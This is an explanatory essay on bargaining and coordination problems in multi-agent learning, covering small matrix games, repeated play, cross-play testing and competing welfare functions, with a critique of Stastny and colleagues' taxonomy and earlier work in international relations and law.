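# Bargaining problems in multi-agent learning: why several efficient outcomes are harder than one

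## What are mixed-motive games and bargaining problems?

A mixed-motive game is a situation in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Game theorists use "game" for any situation in which each party's result depends on what the others do, such as a wage negotiation or a round of poker. A bargaining problem is a mixed-motive game with several good ways to cooperate, where the players prefer different ones. Everyone would rather have some agreement than none, but if they all hold out for the one they prefer, they can all lose. Economists have written about such problems since the 1950s. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that multi-agent learning, the part of machine learning that deals with several learning programs in one environment, has mostly used games with a single cooperative outcome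 on which all players can agree.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) imagined a house worth $20,000 to its one interested buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. Announcing that price does little good, because the seller knows the buyer would pay more if he had to. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who can see the bet must take $16,000 or keep the house. A buyer who acts for a board of directors gets the same advantage if the board has authorised only $16,000 and cannot meet again for months.

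The seller can likewise commit to accepting no less than $19,000. Schelling supposed that the two bargain by letter, in a culture where a certain oath is absolutely binding. The oath takes effect when one party signs it, but the other learns of it only when the letter arrives. If both sign before either letter arrives, the buyer cannot pay more than $16,000, the seller cannot accept less than $19,000, and there is no sale, even though neither has lied or misjudged the value of the house.

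Suppose the seller would rather keep the house than take less than $15,000. At a price of $16,000, the buyer gains $4,000 and the seller gains $1,000. The pair (4,000, 1,000) is a payoff profile, a list of what each player gets from an outcome. At $19,000, the profile is (1,000, 4,000). Both profiles are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change could make one player better off without making the other worse off. The same is true of the profile for every other price between $15,000 and $20,000. If the sale fails, neither player gains anything, and the resulting profile, (0, 0), is called the disagreement point.

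A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Suppose the buyer writes down the most he will pay while the seller writes down the least she will take. If both write $16,000, neither can do better alone, because a lower limit from the buyer or a higher one from the seller would prevent the sale. The same holds if both write $17,000 or $19,000. The definition gives no reason to prefer one of these equilibria to another, and Schelling thought the logic of the situation gave none either, since at any price in the range at least one party would have settled for less, and the other knows it. If the buyer writes $16,000 and the seller writes $19,000, there is no sale, even though each has chosen a strategy that belongs to one of the equilibria.

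House sales are typical in this respect. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that in the vast majority of real strategic interactions the parties' objectives are neither identical nor completely opposed.

### Four small games

Four games with two players and two actions each are enough to explain most of the research. The players choose at the same time. In each cell, the first number is Player 1's payoff and the second is Player 2's.

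| Prisoner's dilemma | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | -1, -1 | -3, 0 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0, -3 | -2, -2 |

These payoffs come from *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whether the other cooperates (0 rather than -1) or defects (-2 rather than -3). The only equilibrium is therefore for both to defect, which leaves both worse off than if both had cooperated. A game with this structure is a social dilemma, in which each player is tempted to act in a way that leaves everyone worse off if everyone does it. The difficulty is this temptation, since the players don't really disagree about what cooperating would mean.

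| Pure coordination | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a pure coordination problem, the players want only to match, and neither cares which option they match on. The usual example is driving on the left or the right. Coordination can still fail. Hammond and colleagues took two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 and gave one extra training on the American rule of pulling right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on an Indian convention of pulling left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training. Because the experimenters built in the mismatch, the results give some indication of how much harm incompatible habits do, but not of how often they arise. Still, a pure coordination problem is easy to settle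 if the parties can talk, because one can announce a side of the road and the other has no reason to object.

| Symmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Two friends want to go to a concert together, but Player 1 prefers Bach and Player 2 prefers Stravinsky. For both, the worst outcome is going to different concerts. This is already a bargaining problem, because both matching outcomes are Pareto-optimal equilibria and each friend prefers a different one. An obvious solution is to toss a coin that both can see. Each friend then has an expected payoff of 2.5, and the procedure favours neither.

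| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The players want and fear the same things as before, but the game is no longer symmetric, because Bach gives (4, 1) and no outcome gives (1, 4). Flipping a coin now gives Player 1 an average of 3 and Player 2 an average of 1.5, so it no longer treats them equally. Bach has the larger total (5 against 4), while Stravinsky gives both players 2. Which outcome is better depends on the welfare function, the rule for scoring payoff profiles from an impartial standpoint.

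Neither player in this game is tempted to cheat. Once both are at the Bach concert, Player 2 would get 0 instead of 1 by leaving. The game is useful for research because the temptation to cheat, which drives the prisoner's dilemma, cannot explain a failure to cooperate in it.

### What repetition changes

When the same players meet repeatedly, they can reward or punish each other for earlier moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player can cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. Suppose a payoff in the next round counts for a fraction γ of the same payoff now (γ is the discount factor, and a patient player has a γ close to 1). Against this strategy, cooperating forever brings -1 per round, for a total of -1/(1-γ). Defecting brings 0 now and -2 in every later round, for a total of -2γ/(1-γ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever γ is 1/2 or more. At γ = 0.96,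 the value Stastny and colleagues used for the experiments in their draft, the total is -25 for cooperating and -48 for defecting.

The general result is the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Informally, if players are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible average payoffs as an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided each player gets at least what that player can guarantee alone. "Feasible" means some pattern of play over time produces those averages.

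Repeated play helps in the prisoner's dilemma because mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but its effect in Bach or Stravinsky is mixed. In the asymmetric version, Player 1 can guarantee an average of 4/3 by choosing Bach with probability 1/3, and Player 2 can guarantee 2/3 by choosing it with probability 2/3. Both players get more than these guarantees if they coordinate on Bach every round, Stravinsky every round, or any mixture of the two, such as alternating, which yields (3, 1.5). Patient players can sustain all of these patterns, and all are Pareto-optimal. Repetition therefore expands two sensible agreements into a continuum, which the players rank in opposite orders.

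The repeated prisoner's dilemma also has unequal equilibria. Player 1 could defect every fourth round while Player 2 always cooperates, giving them average payoffs of -0.75 and -1.5 respectively. Player 2 might accept this because permanent mutual defection would give -2. But because the game is symmetric, as Stastny and colleagues noted in their draft, two people who separately look for a Pareto-optimal arrangement that treats the players alike will both arrive at constant cooperation.

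### Agents that learn, and the people behind them

In most of the experiments, the players are programs trained by reinforcement learning. A designer specifies a numerical reward, the program tries out actions, and training adjusts the program to take rewarding actions more often. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent has observed. A policy can be a large neural network, but for repeated Bach or Stravinsky it can also be a short list of probabilities, one for each pair of choices the players might have made in the previous round.

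An agent's principal is the person or organisation that trains and deploys it. Stastny and colleagues had in mind two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them, then deploy the systems without consulting each other. Their draft compared a trained system to the buyer's agent in the house sale, because the system is implicitly committed to some trade-off between its principal's goals and those of others, much as the buyer's agent is committed to the board's instructions.

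A fixed policy is more like the crossed letters than the bet, because it settles the agent's position before the other side's position is known. Schelling's buyer binds himself on purpose, and he gains by it only if the seller can see that he has done so. The other side may be unable to see a commitment inside a neural network, and the agent's principal may never have meant to make it. The comparison also becomes weaker the more agents keep learning after deployment or can talk beforehand.

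AI agents already negotiate for people and companies. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) described agents that negotiate supplier contracts. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week trial at the AI company's San Francisco office in December 2025, Claude models negotiated over employees' belongings and closed 186 deals. Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026) reported that the models acted for 69 people, who did not intervene in the negotiations. All the agents in the trial came from one developer, which may have made agreement easier, but future negotiations may involve several developers' agents. Exame also described Google's Agent2Agent standard, which lets agents from different companies exchange information, and Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* expected Anthropic's agents to meet competitors' agents increasingly often.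 NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, relaying a Financial Times report, said that Anthropic was consulting law firms about "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. If each developer writes its own norms, agents from different developers may follow different ones.

Researchers use cross-play, which pairs policies from separate training runs, to find out how agents would fare with a stranger. Self-play instead tests policies that were trained together. The two tests can give very different results in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. If one training run ends with both policies choosing Bach every round and another ends with both choosing Stravinsky, both runs look successful in self-play, with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2). But when Player 1 from the Bach run is paired with Player 2 from the Stravinsky run, they get (0, 0) in every round. The other two policies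 also get (0, 0), even though each chooses the concert that the other prefers, so the failure does not require greed on either side.

Cross-play is already a standard test for agents that share a goal. Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, paired separately trained agents in a grid and used the average score over all pairs of different agents as an easily computed indication of whether a training method might produce agents that can work with unfamiliar people. The separate runs in such a test often differ only in their seed, the number that starts the random choices made during training, whereas two companies' systems would differ in much more. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) therefore also paired agents across different implementations, including two kinds of neural network, in the game Yokai, with eight seeds for each. A good cross-play score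 between near-identical training runs is thus weak evidence about systems built by different companies.

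## Where does the line between the two classes run?

A developer cannot test her agent against every unfamiliar agent it may meet, so she needs a way to tell from the game alone whether a clash is likely. Stastny and colleagues offered a small taxonomy for this purpose. They call a game a coordination problem if it has several Pareto-optimal equilibria and players who disagree about which one they are playing reach none of them. It is a pure coordination problem if the players' preferences among these equilibria coincide, and a bargaining problem if they conflict.

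Only efficient equilibria count in this taxonomy. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium and so is both hunting hare, but both hunters prefer (4, 4) to (3, 3). They agree on the best outcome, and their difficulty is the risk of hunting stag alone. In *Beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma*, McAdams (2008) recommends the stag hunt, among other games, to his fellow legal scholars and calls it a coordination game. It falls outside this taxonomy, however, because it has only one efficient equilibrium.

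Agents with identical interests can still fail to coordinate. Garrido-Merchán (2026) observes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a planner who controls every agent can treat a game with shared payoffs as one large decision problem. Solving that problem gives the best achievable payoff, but when several joint actions achieve it, the solution does not determine which one each independent learner will pick. Two learners can therefore each carry out half of a different optimal plan.

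Stastny and colleagues divide bargaining problems further by symmetry. They call a two-player game symmetric if the players can reach the profile (b, a) whenever they can reach (a, b). One reason they give for the distinction is John Nash's theorem that every finite symmetric game has a symmetric equilibrium, which strangers might naturally expect each other to play. But that equilibrium can be worse for both players than coordinating on either player's favourite. In symmetric Bach or Stravinsky, it has each friend choose their favourite concert with probability 3/5, so they meet only 12 times in 25 and get 1.2 each on average. Even the disappointed friend gets 2 when they match. Using the coin that both can see gives each friend 2.5 on average, which is a much better reason to think symmetric games are easy.

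The definition is also looser than the usual one, because it considers only payoffs, not moves. Suppose one player proposes a division of $10 and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. For every possible division, there is another with the payoffs swapped, so the game counts as symmetric even though the players have very different powers. The looser definition is fine for judging outcomes impartially, but Nash's theorem does not cover such a game.

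Some asymmetric bargaining problems are not hard. Stastny and colleagues imagine a version of Bach or Stravinsky in which the two matching outcomes have payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). Both are Pareto-optimal equilibria, and Player 2 slightly prefers (1, 11). But an impartial judge must rate (1, 11) as highly as (11, 1), which is worse for both players than (15, 10), so the judge must prefer (15, 10). Player 2 can still hold out for (1, 11), but not on grounds of fairness. If the players can take turns, there is again some room for honest disagreement about what is fair. Choosing Player 2's preferred concert every third time would give each player about 10.3 on average, the most the worse-off player can get, but it would lower the average total from 25 to about 20.7.

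### Temptation and disagreement are separate properties

A game can be a social dilemma, a bargaining problem, both or neither, although the prisoner's dilemma and asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky can suggest that every mixed-motive game is just one or the other. Stastny and colleagues gave the two properties separate columns in their list of test environments, and one of the environments they built has both properties. Four small games cover all the combinations.

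| | Not a bargaining problem | Bargaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a social dilemma** | Pure coordination | Bach or Stravinsky |
| **Social dilemma** | Prisoner's dilemma, played once | Chicken |

The prisoner's dilemma becomes Chicken if mutual defection gives each player -4 instead of -2 and the other payoffs stay the same. It is still better to defect against a cooperator, for 0 rather than -1, but it is now better to cooperate with a defector, for -3 rather than -4. If neither player randomizes, the equilibria are the two outcomes in which one player defects and the other cooperates, with payoffs (0, -3) and (-3, 0). Both are Pareto-optimal, but each player prefers a different one, and if both defect to hold out for the one they prefer, they each get -4.

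As McAdams noted, the two games differ only in the order of the two worst payoffs. A small error in estimating the payoff from mutual defection can therefore put a game in the wrong class.

Temptation and disagreement can also arise at different levels of the same game. In the following example, which McAdams adapted from the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast, there are two ways to cooperate, plan A and plan B.

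| | Player 2 follows plan A | Player 2 follows plan B | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 follows plan A** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 follows plan B** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is the best reply to anything the other player does, so in a single round this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the game repeats, the threat of permanent defection can keep both players following a plan. Under plan A, Player 2 gets 2 per round, but could instead take 4 once and then 1 in every later round. Staying with the plan is at least as good if the discount factor γ is 2/3 or more. For Player 1, who gets 3 per round, the threshold is 1/3. But patience doesn't determine which plan they follow. If each follows the plan they prefer, both get 1 per round, the same as under mutual defection.

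Garrett and Weingast were thinking of treaties. Suppose two countries agree to cut tariffs, each ready to retaliate if the other cheats, and one then passes a health or labour law that keeps out some of the other's goods. Whether this is cheating depends on a standard they may never have settled. The country that passed the law can believe it is keeping the agreement, so if its partner punishes it for a breach, it may well respond as if to an unprovoked attack. McAdams thought such disputes might be the biggest obstacle to long-term cooperation. He gave other examples, such as neighbouring ranchers who disagree about how often to mend a fence, but did not count how often cooperation failed for this reason.

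### The repeated prisoner's dilemma has many efficient equilibria

Patient players who meet repeatedly in a prisoner's dilemma can sustain a range of efficient outcomes. Only the single-round game has one equilibrium, which is mutual defection. A simpler way to distinguish the two classes, that social dilemmas have a single cooperative equilibrium and bargaining problems have several, is therefore wrong if taken literally. The same is true of Stastny and colleagues' description of the repeated prisoner's dilemma as having a single "cooperative" equilibrium.

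One of them is the arrangement from earlier in which Player 1 alone defects every fourth round, for averages of (-0.75, -1.5). This is efficient because twice Player 1's payoff plus Player 2's is -3 when both cooperate or Player 1 alone defects, and -6 in the other two cells. No pattern of play can therefore average more than -3. The arrangement reaches that limit, so any change that helps one player must hurt the other.

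The arrangement is also an equilibrium for patient players if any departure from the pattern leads to permanent mutual defection. Player 2 is then most tempted to defect in the round just before Player 1's turn to defect. At γ = 0.96, defecting in that round is worth a total of -48 to Player 2, while following the pattern is worth about -38.

Defecting in one round out of four is only one possibility. If Player 1 alone defects in a fraction t of the rounds, the profile is (-1 + t, -1 - 2t), which leaves Player 2 better off than the -2 of mutual defection for any t below one half. Each of these profiles has a mirror image in which Player 2 does the defecting, such as (-1.5, -0.75), and the players rank the whole range in opposite orders. They can also fail to reach any of these profiles. If Player 1 expects to defect every fourth round and Player 2 expects constant cooperation, Player 2 will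 see the defection as a breach and start to punish. Under a literal reading of the 2021 definition, the repeated prisoner's dilemma is therefore a symmetric bargaining problem.

Economists had noticed this long before. Conley and Chakravorti (2004), in *Bargaining efficiency and the repeated prisoners' dilemma*, treat the choice among the repeated game's many efficient equilibria as a "battle of the sexes", the older name for Bach or Stravinsky. In their model, players who favour different rules for dividing the gains choose between those rules at random. Averaging two efficient profiles usually gives an inefficient one, but Conley and Chakravorti proved that the average is efficient in every prisoner's dilemma if the two rules are Nash's and that of Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, both standard. Taub and Kıbrıs (2004), in *Bargaining power in stationary parallelogram games*, analysed bargaining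 power in a variant of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that when the set of possible payoffs was asymmetric, the player with more power got the larger share.

### Drawing the line at impartial standards

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has only one profile that an impartial judge would choose, (-1, -1). Such a judge rates (-0.75, -1.5) and its mirror image equally. If the judge also doesn't favor inequality for its own sake, the average of the two, (-1.125, -1.125), is at least as good as either. Constant cooperation is better still, because it gives both players -1. The same steps lead from any other profile to (-1, -1), because no cell of the game has payoffs that total more than -2.

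Stastny and colleagues wrote that all impartial welfare functions recommend the fair coin in symmetric games, which is true only with the assumption about inequality. A rule that scores an outcome by its largest share is impartial, since it ignores who gets that share, but in symmetric Bach or Stravinsky it gives either concert a score of 3 and the coin toss 2.5. Few people would defend such a rule as fair, so adding the assumption is more a correction to the argument than an objection to it.

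In their March 2021 draft, Stastny and colleagues had built competing standards into the definition. They start from a set of welfare functions and keep those that some equilibrium of the game maximises. The game is a "mixed-motive coordination problem" if, for some two of the remaining functions, the result is never Pareto-optimal when Player 1 uses a policy that is optimal under one and Player 2 uses a policy that is optimal under the other.

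In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the total payoff is largest when both players choose Bach, and the minimum payoff is largest when both choose Stravinsky. If one player follows the first standard and the other follows the second, they go to different concerts. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, constant cooperation maximizes all four welfare functions listed in the draft, so players who follow different functions do not clash.

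The word "whenever" makes this class narrower than the later one. In a single round of symmetric Bach or Stravinsky, both concerts give the same total payoff and the same minimum payoff, so both are optimal under either standard. The friends may still end up at different concerts, but their standards do not force them to. The draft's definition therefore excludes this game, while the published taxonomy counts it as a symmetric bargaining problem.

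The draft's dividing line better identifies where well-meaning designers will run into trouble. It separates games in which impartial standards lead to the same profile from games in which they lead to incompatible ones. Only the second kind allows what Stastny and colleagues call normative disagreement, in which principals have built their agents to follow different welfare functions, each defensible on its own.

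So it is no longer true that willing cooperators in a social dilemma have nothing left to dispute. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player's average payoff in an efficient equilibrium can be anywhere from about -2 to about -0.5, so two companies can disagree over which equilibrium their agents should play. They avoid this dispute only if both look for an even-handed arrangement. A company that understands the game may still train its agent to defect every fourth round, and to punish anyone who retaliates, because it wants a higher payoff for itself.

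Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that they assume reasonable principals. They consider this a minimal assumption because anyone who insists on an equilibrium that no impartial standard supports knows that negotiations may fail. Schelling's house buyer, however, made his bet despite knowing this risk.

The draft's line also depends on which standards are in the set. If total payoff is the only standard, no game counts as hard, because a conflict requires at least two standards. The number of hard games therefore depends partly on how many ideas of fairness the designer considers reasonable, and designers in different countries may disagree about that.

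Finally, the claim about prisoner's dilemmas holds only for symmetric ones. Suppose the payoffs are (4, 1) for mutual cooperation, (0, 0) for mutual defection, (5, -1) when only Player 1 defects and (-1, 2) when only Player 2 defects. Defecting is still each player's best reply to either move. Constant cooperation has the largest total, but it leaves Player 2 with 1. If Player 2 defects every second round while Player 1 always cooperates, both average 1.5, the most that the worse-off player can get. An agent built to maximise the total and punish every defection would then punish defections that the other designer had included for fairness. With unequal payoffs, the standard example of a social dilemma therefore becomes an asymmetric bargaining problem when it is repeated.

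Stastny and colleagues also say that normative disagreement comes in degrees, and give as an example measure the difference between the highest attainable total and the highest attainable minimum. This is a poor measure because it equals 1 in the pure coordination game, where the highest total is 2 and the highest minimum is 1, even though the players don't disagree about anything. It would be more informative to measure how far the total falls below its maximum at the outcome with the highest minimum, and how far the minimum falls below its maximum at the outcome with the highest total.

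### Earlier versions in international relations and law

Scholars of international relations drew a similar line in the 1980s. In a 1982 article, reprinted with slight changes in *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), Stein examined why states that answer to no higher authority set up regimes, by which he meant arrangements for deciding jointly. In a "dilemma of common interests", states that decide independently reach an equilibrium even though another outcome would be better for all of them. The prisoner's dilemma is the classic case. Stein thought it had attracted so much attention because it is the only two-player game in which both players have a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the other does, and still end up at an outcome that both would trade for another.

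It leaves out the "dilemma of common aversions", in which the states share a wish to avoid a particular outcome and need to coordinate to do so. Stein held that this coordination enforces itself, as it does for two friends who have both arrived at the Bach concert. A regime built on common interests must also guard against cheating.

Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, called it a mistake to treat the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. He kept it as one model and added a coordination game as another, comparing the two along several dimensions, including the number of players, the number of rounds and the distribution of power. He argued that the two problems have different consequences for how stable and adaptable international institutions are, and for what a dominant state contributes to them.

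Conflict over shares is most prominent in *Global Communications and National Power* (Krasner, 1991). In his view, states dealing with broadcasting, the allocation of radio frequencies, telecommunications and remote sensing disagreed about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of all Pareto-optimal outcomes, and were not trapped in a bad equilibrium. Krasner complained that research on regimes had concentrated on market failure, where everyone stands to gain from a repair. He explained the results by the states' interests and relative power. He draws the line close to the literal definition of 2021, because states can fight over the frontier without any of them appealing to fairness.

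McAdams found the same neglect in law. On 12 August 2008, he searched a database of legal journals and found 3,051 documents that mentioned the prisoner's dilemma, but only 243 that mentioned any of three coordination games: the stag hunt, Chicken or the battle of the sexes. He suspected that lawyers liked the prisoner's dilemma because its single equilibrium gives a tidy prediction and because a legal sanction that solves it makes everyone better off. To show how special the prisoner's dilemma is, he changed the story so that the two prisoners can defeat a conspiracy charge if both name the same one of them as the sole culprit. They now need to agree on whom to name, and each would prefer to name the other.

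McAdams argues that the prisoner's dilemma obscures inequality, because its solution has no losers. He argues that it also obscures the role of history and culture, which can determine which equilibrium people reach when payoffs do not, and the power of law to guide people merely by telling them what to expect of each other. His point about inequality fits the single-round game better than the repeated one, where Player 2 may have to accept a payoff of -1.5.

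McAdams also argued that coordination problems are at least as common as prisoner's dilemmas. He cited a count by the political scientist Katharina Holzinger in which 11 of the 78 distinct games with two players, two actions and no ties are versions of his three coordination games, and four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. He admitted that these counts would predict how often people face each problem only if payoffs were drawn at random.

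Stastny and colleagues credited both Snidal and McAdams in their draft. According to Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), writers in the 1980s thought cooperation was more difficult in situations that resemble the prisoner's dilemma, so Stastny and colleagues did not inherit from them the view that bargaining problems are the harder class.

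## Why can fair-minded parties disagree about the best outcome?

In the house sale, the buyer and seller have $5,000 to share, and a price of $17,500 gives each $2,500. People with quite different ideas of fairness could accept that price. They start to disagree when the total gain isn't fixed, because raising one player's gain by a unit may then lower the other's by more or less than a unit. Economists have proposed many welfare functions for such cases, and four of them are enough to show why the choice is hard.

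### Four welfare functions

Let u₁ and u₂ be the players' payoffs from an outcome, and d₁ and d₂ their payoffs at the disagreement point. Let b₁ be the most Player 1 could get from an agreement that gives Player 2 at least d₂, and define b₂ in the same way for Player 2. Under each function, the best agreement is the one with the highest score.

| Welfare function | Score | Choice in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky |
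|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | u₁ + u₂ | (4, 1) |
| Egalitarian | the smaller of u₁ − d₁ and u₂ − d₂ | (2, 2) |
| Nash | (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) | (3, 1.5) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | the smaller of (u₁ − d₁)/(b₁ − d₁) and (u₂ − d₂)/(b₂ − d₂) | (3, 1.5) |

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) introduced the product in the third row. The product is zero if either player gains nothing, and for a given total gain it is largest when the players gain equally. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) introduced the rule in the last row, which measures each player's gain as a fraction of the most that player could gain. The egalitarian score can be the same for two outcomes, such as (2, 2) and (3, 2), so Stastny and colleagues also require the outcome to be Pareto-optimal.

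To check the last column, suppose the friends choose Bach in a fraction p of the rounds and Stravinsky in the rest, with a disagreement point of (0, 0). Their average payoffs are 2 + 2p and 2 − p. The total is 4 + p, which is largest when they always choose Bach. The smaller payoff is 2 − p, which is largest when they never choose Bach. The product is 4 + 2p − 2p², which peaks at 4.5 when p = 1/2. The players' highest possible payoffs are 4 and 2, and at p = 1/2 each player gets three quarters of their own maximum. The four functions therefore give three different values of p.

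The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions therefore both select a fair coin flip, which gives Player 1 twice as much as Player 2. But this outcome is available only if the friends can flip a coin or take turns. If they have to choose one concert for good, the product is 4 for both concerts, and neither function ranks one above the other.

A similar calculation shows why constant cooperation maximizes all four functions in the symmetric prisoner's dilemma. Take mutual defection, (−2, −2), as the disagreement point. If Player 1 alone defects in a fraction t of the rounds, the players gain 1 + t and 1 − 2t over that point. The total gain is 2 − t, the smaller gain is 1 − 2t, and the product is 1 − t − 2t², so all three are largest when t is zero. Each player could gain at most 1.5, so the smaller gain as a fraction of that maximum is (1 − 2t)/1.5, which is also largest when t is zero. The same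 holds if Player 2 defects instead.

The four functions can also agree in symmetric Bach or Stravinsky if the friends have a coin that both can see. Tossing the coin gives each friend 2.5 on average, which maximises the smaller payoff, the product and the smaller fraction. It also maximises the utilitarian total, but so does any other way of dividing their choices between Bach and Stravinsky, because the total is always 5.

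The parties can also dispute which disagreement point to use. In the asymmetric game, it could be the average payoffs the players can guarantee alone, 4/3 and 2/3, instead of (0, 0). The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions still select (3, 1.5), but the egalitarian choice moves from (2, 2) to about (2.44, 1.78), because the function equalises gains and Player 1's disagreement payoff is now higher than Player 2's. Two egalitarians can therefore disagree if one wants equal payoffs and the other wants equal gains. The utilitarian function ignores the disagreement point, so it would select (4, 1) even if Player 2 could get 1.2 without an agreement.

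### The axioms that separate them

Economists compare welfare functions by their axioms, which are general properties that a function may or may not have.

| Axiom | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Independence of payoff units | no | no | yes | yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | yes | yes | yes | no |
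| Resource monotonicity | no | yes | no | only if b₁ and b₂ stay the same |

A function is impartial if its score stays the same when the players swap payoffs. For the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions, the players' disagreement payoffs and best payoffs must be swapped too. All four functions are impartial, so a commitment to impartiality does not help to choose among them.

A function is independent of payoff units if multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number does not change which outcome it selects. Doubling Player 2's payoffs doubles every product, so the same outcome still has the largest product. It also leaves every fraction in the Kalai-Smorodinsky score unchanged. Garrido-Merchán mistakenly lists the Kalai-Smorodinsky function as dependent on units.

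Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that removing options other than the recommended outcome doesn't change the recommendation. Nash defended this by imagining two people who agree on a fair bargain from a large set of options. They should be willing to promise to consider only a smaller set that contains the bargain, and after that promise their problem is the same as if only the smaller set had existed.

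Resource monotonicity means that if some outcome becomes more valuable, no player ends up worse off. The Nash function does not have this property. Suppose Player 2 comes to like the Bach concert a little more, so that it gives (4, 1.4) instead of (4, 1). The largest product of the players' payoffs is now 5.6, which they reach by going to Bach every time. Player 2's average payoff therefore falls from 1.5 to 1.4. According to Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, Kalai and Smorodinsky criticised the independence of irrelevant alternatives and replaced it with a form of monotonicity. Their function gives the players (3.25, 1.625) in the new game, so both gain from the change.

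But this protection has limits. If Bach instead gives Player 1 a payoff of 6 and leaves Player 2's at 1, the Kalai-Smorodinsky function recommends about (4.29, 1.43), which gives Player 2 less than the original 1.5. This happens because the function gives weight to each player's best possible payoff, and Player 1's has risen. Stastny and colleagues say the function has resource monotonicity, defined as in the table, but the example shows that it has only a weaker form, a distinction Kıbrıs also draws. The utilitarian function lacks resource monotonicity too. If Bach gave Player 1 only 2.5, Stravinsky would have the higher total, so raising that payoff to 4 switches the choice to Bach and cuts Player 2's payoff from 2 to 1. Of the four functions, only the egalitarian one has the property, and adding a tie-break can remove it even there.

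Nash proved that for convex problems (those that allow lotteries between agreements), his product is the only rule that is efficient, treats symmetric problems symmetrically, and is independent of both units and irrelevant alternatives. The product is not monotonic, so anyone who wants monotonicity has to give up one of these properties. Two people can find each property reasonable on its own and still choose different welfare functions because they gave up different properties.

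### Does the disagreement depend on the choice of units?

A sceptic might say that the dispute over the concerts results only from the scale used for each player's payoffs. If we double Player 2's payoffs, the two concerts give (4, 2) and (2, 4), and the game is symmetric. This doesn't change Player 2's preferences, even between lotteries. Both concerts now have a total of 6, and the egalitarian function selects the coin, so all four functions can select (3, 3), which is (3, 1.5) in the old units. If we instead triple Player 2's original payoffs, the utilitarian and egalitarian functions switch the concerts they favour. The utilitarian function then selects Stravinsky every time, and the egalitarian function selects Bach in four rounds out of five.

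Nash's definition of symmetry supports the sceptic. He called a problem symmetric if some choice of utility units makes it so, and asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky meets that definition. In his example, two people, Bill and Jack, barter small goods, with utility numbers that he called arbitrary. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5 in his solution. If Bill kept his ball, which he values at 2 and Jack values at 1, the gains would be 14 and 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18, but for Nash that comparison is meaningless because the two men's gains have no common unit.

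The objection is serious for artificial agents. A designer can multiply an agent's rewards by ten without changing which policy is best for it, so the reward numbers alone don't show which of two agents gains more. The objection also applies to the experiments by Stastny and colleagues, who trained agents on the total payoff and on a version of it that penalises inequality. Both depend on the units of reward. In their draft, they said they chose these two functions largely for convenience, because standard reinforcement learning can maximise them directly.

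A sceptic who thinks the players' gains cannot be compared has to give up the utilitarian and egalitarian functions in every game, along with the ordinary thought that a deal helps one side much more than the other. But if gains can be compared, doubling one player's payoffs is not just an arbitrary change of units. Kıbrıs describes a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff between 0 and 1, which the candidate wants high and the Union wants low. With equal units, the egalitarian tariff is 1/2. If the Union's payoffs are doubled, it rises to 2/3, because the Union needs a smaller concession to gain as much as the candidate. Whether that change is a distortion or a fair adjustment depends on whether the doubled payoffs describe a real difference between the two sides.

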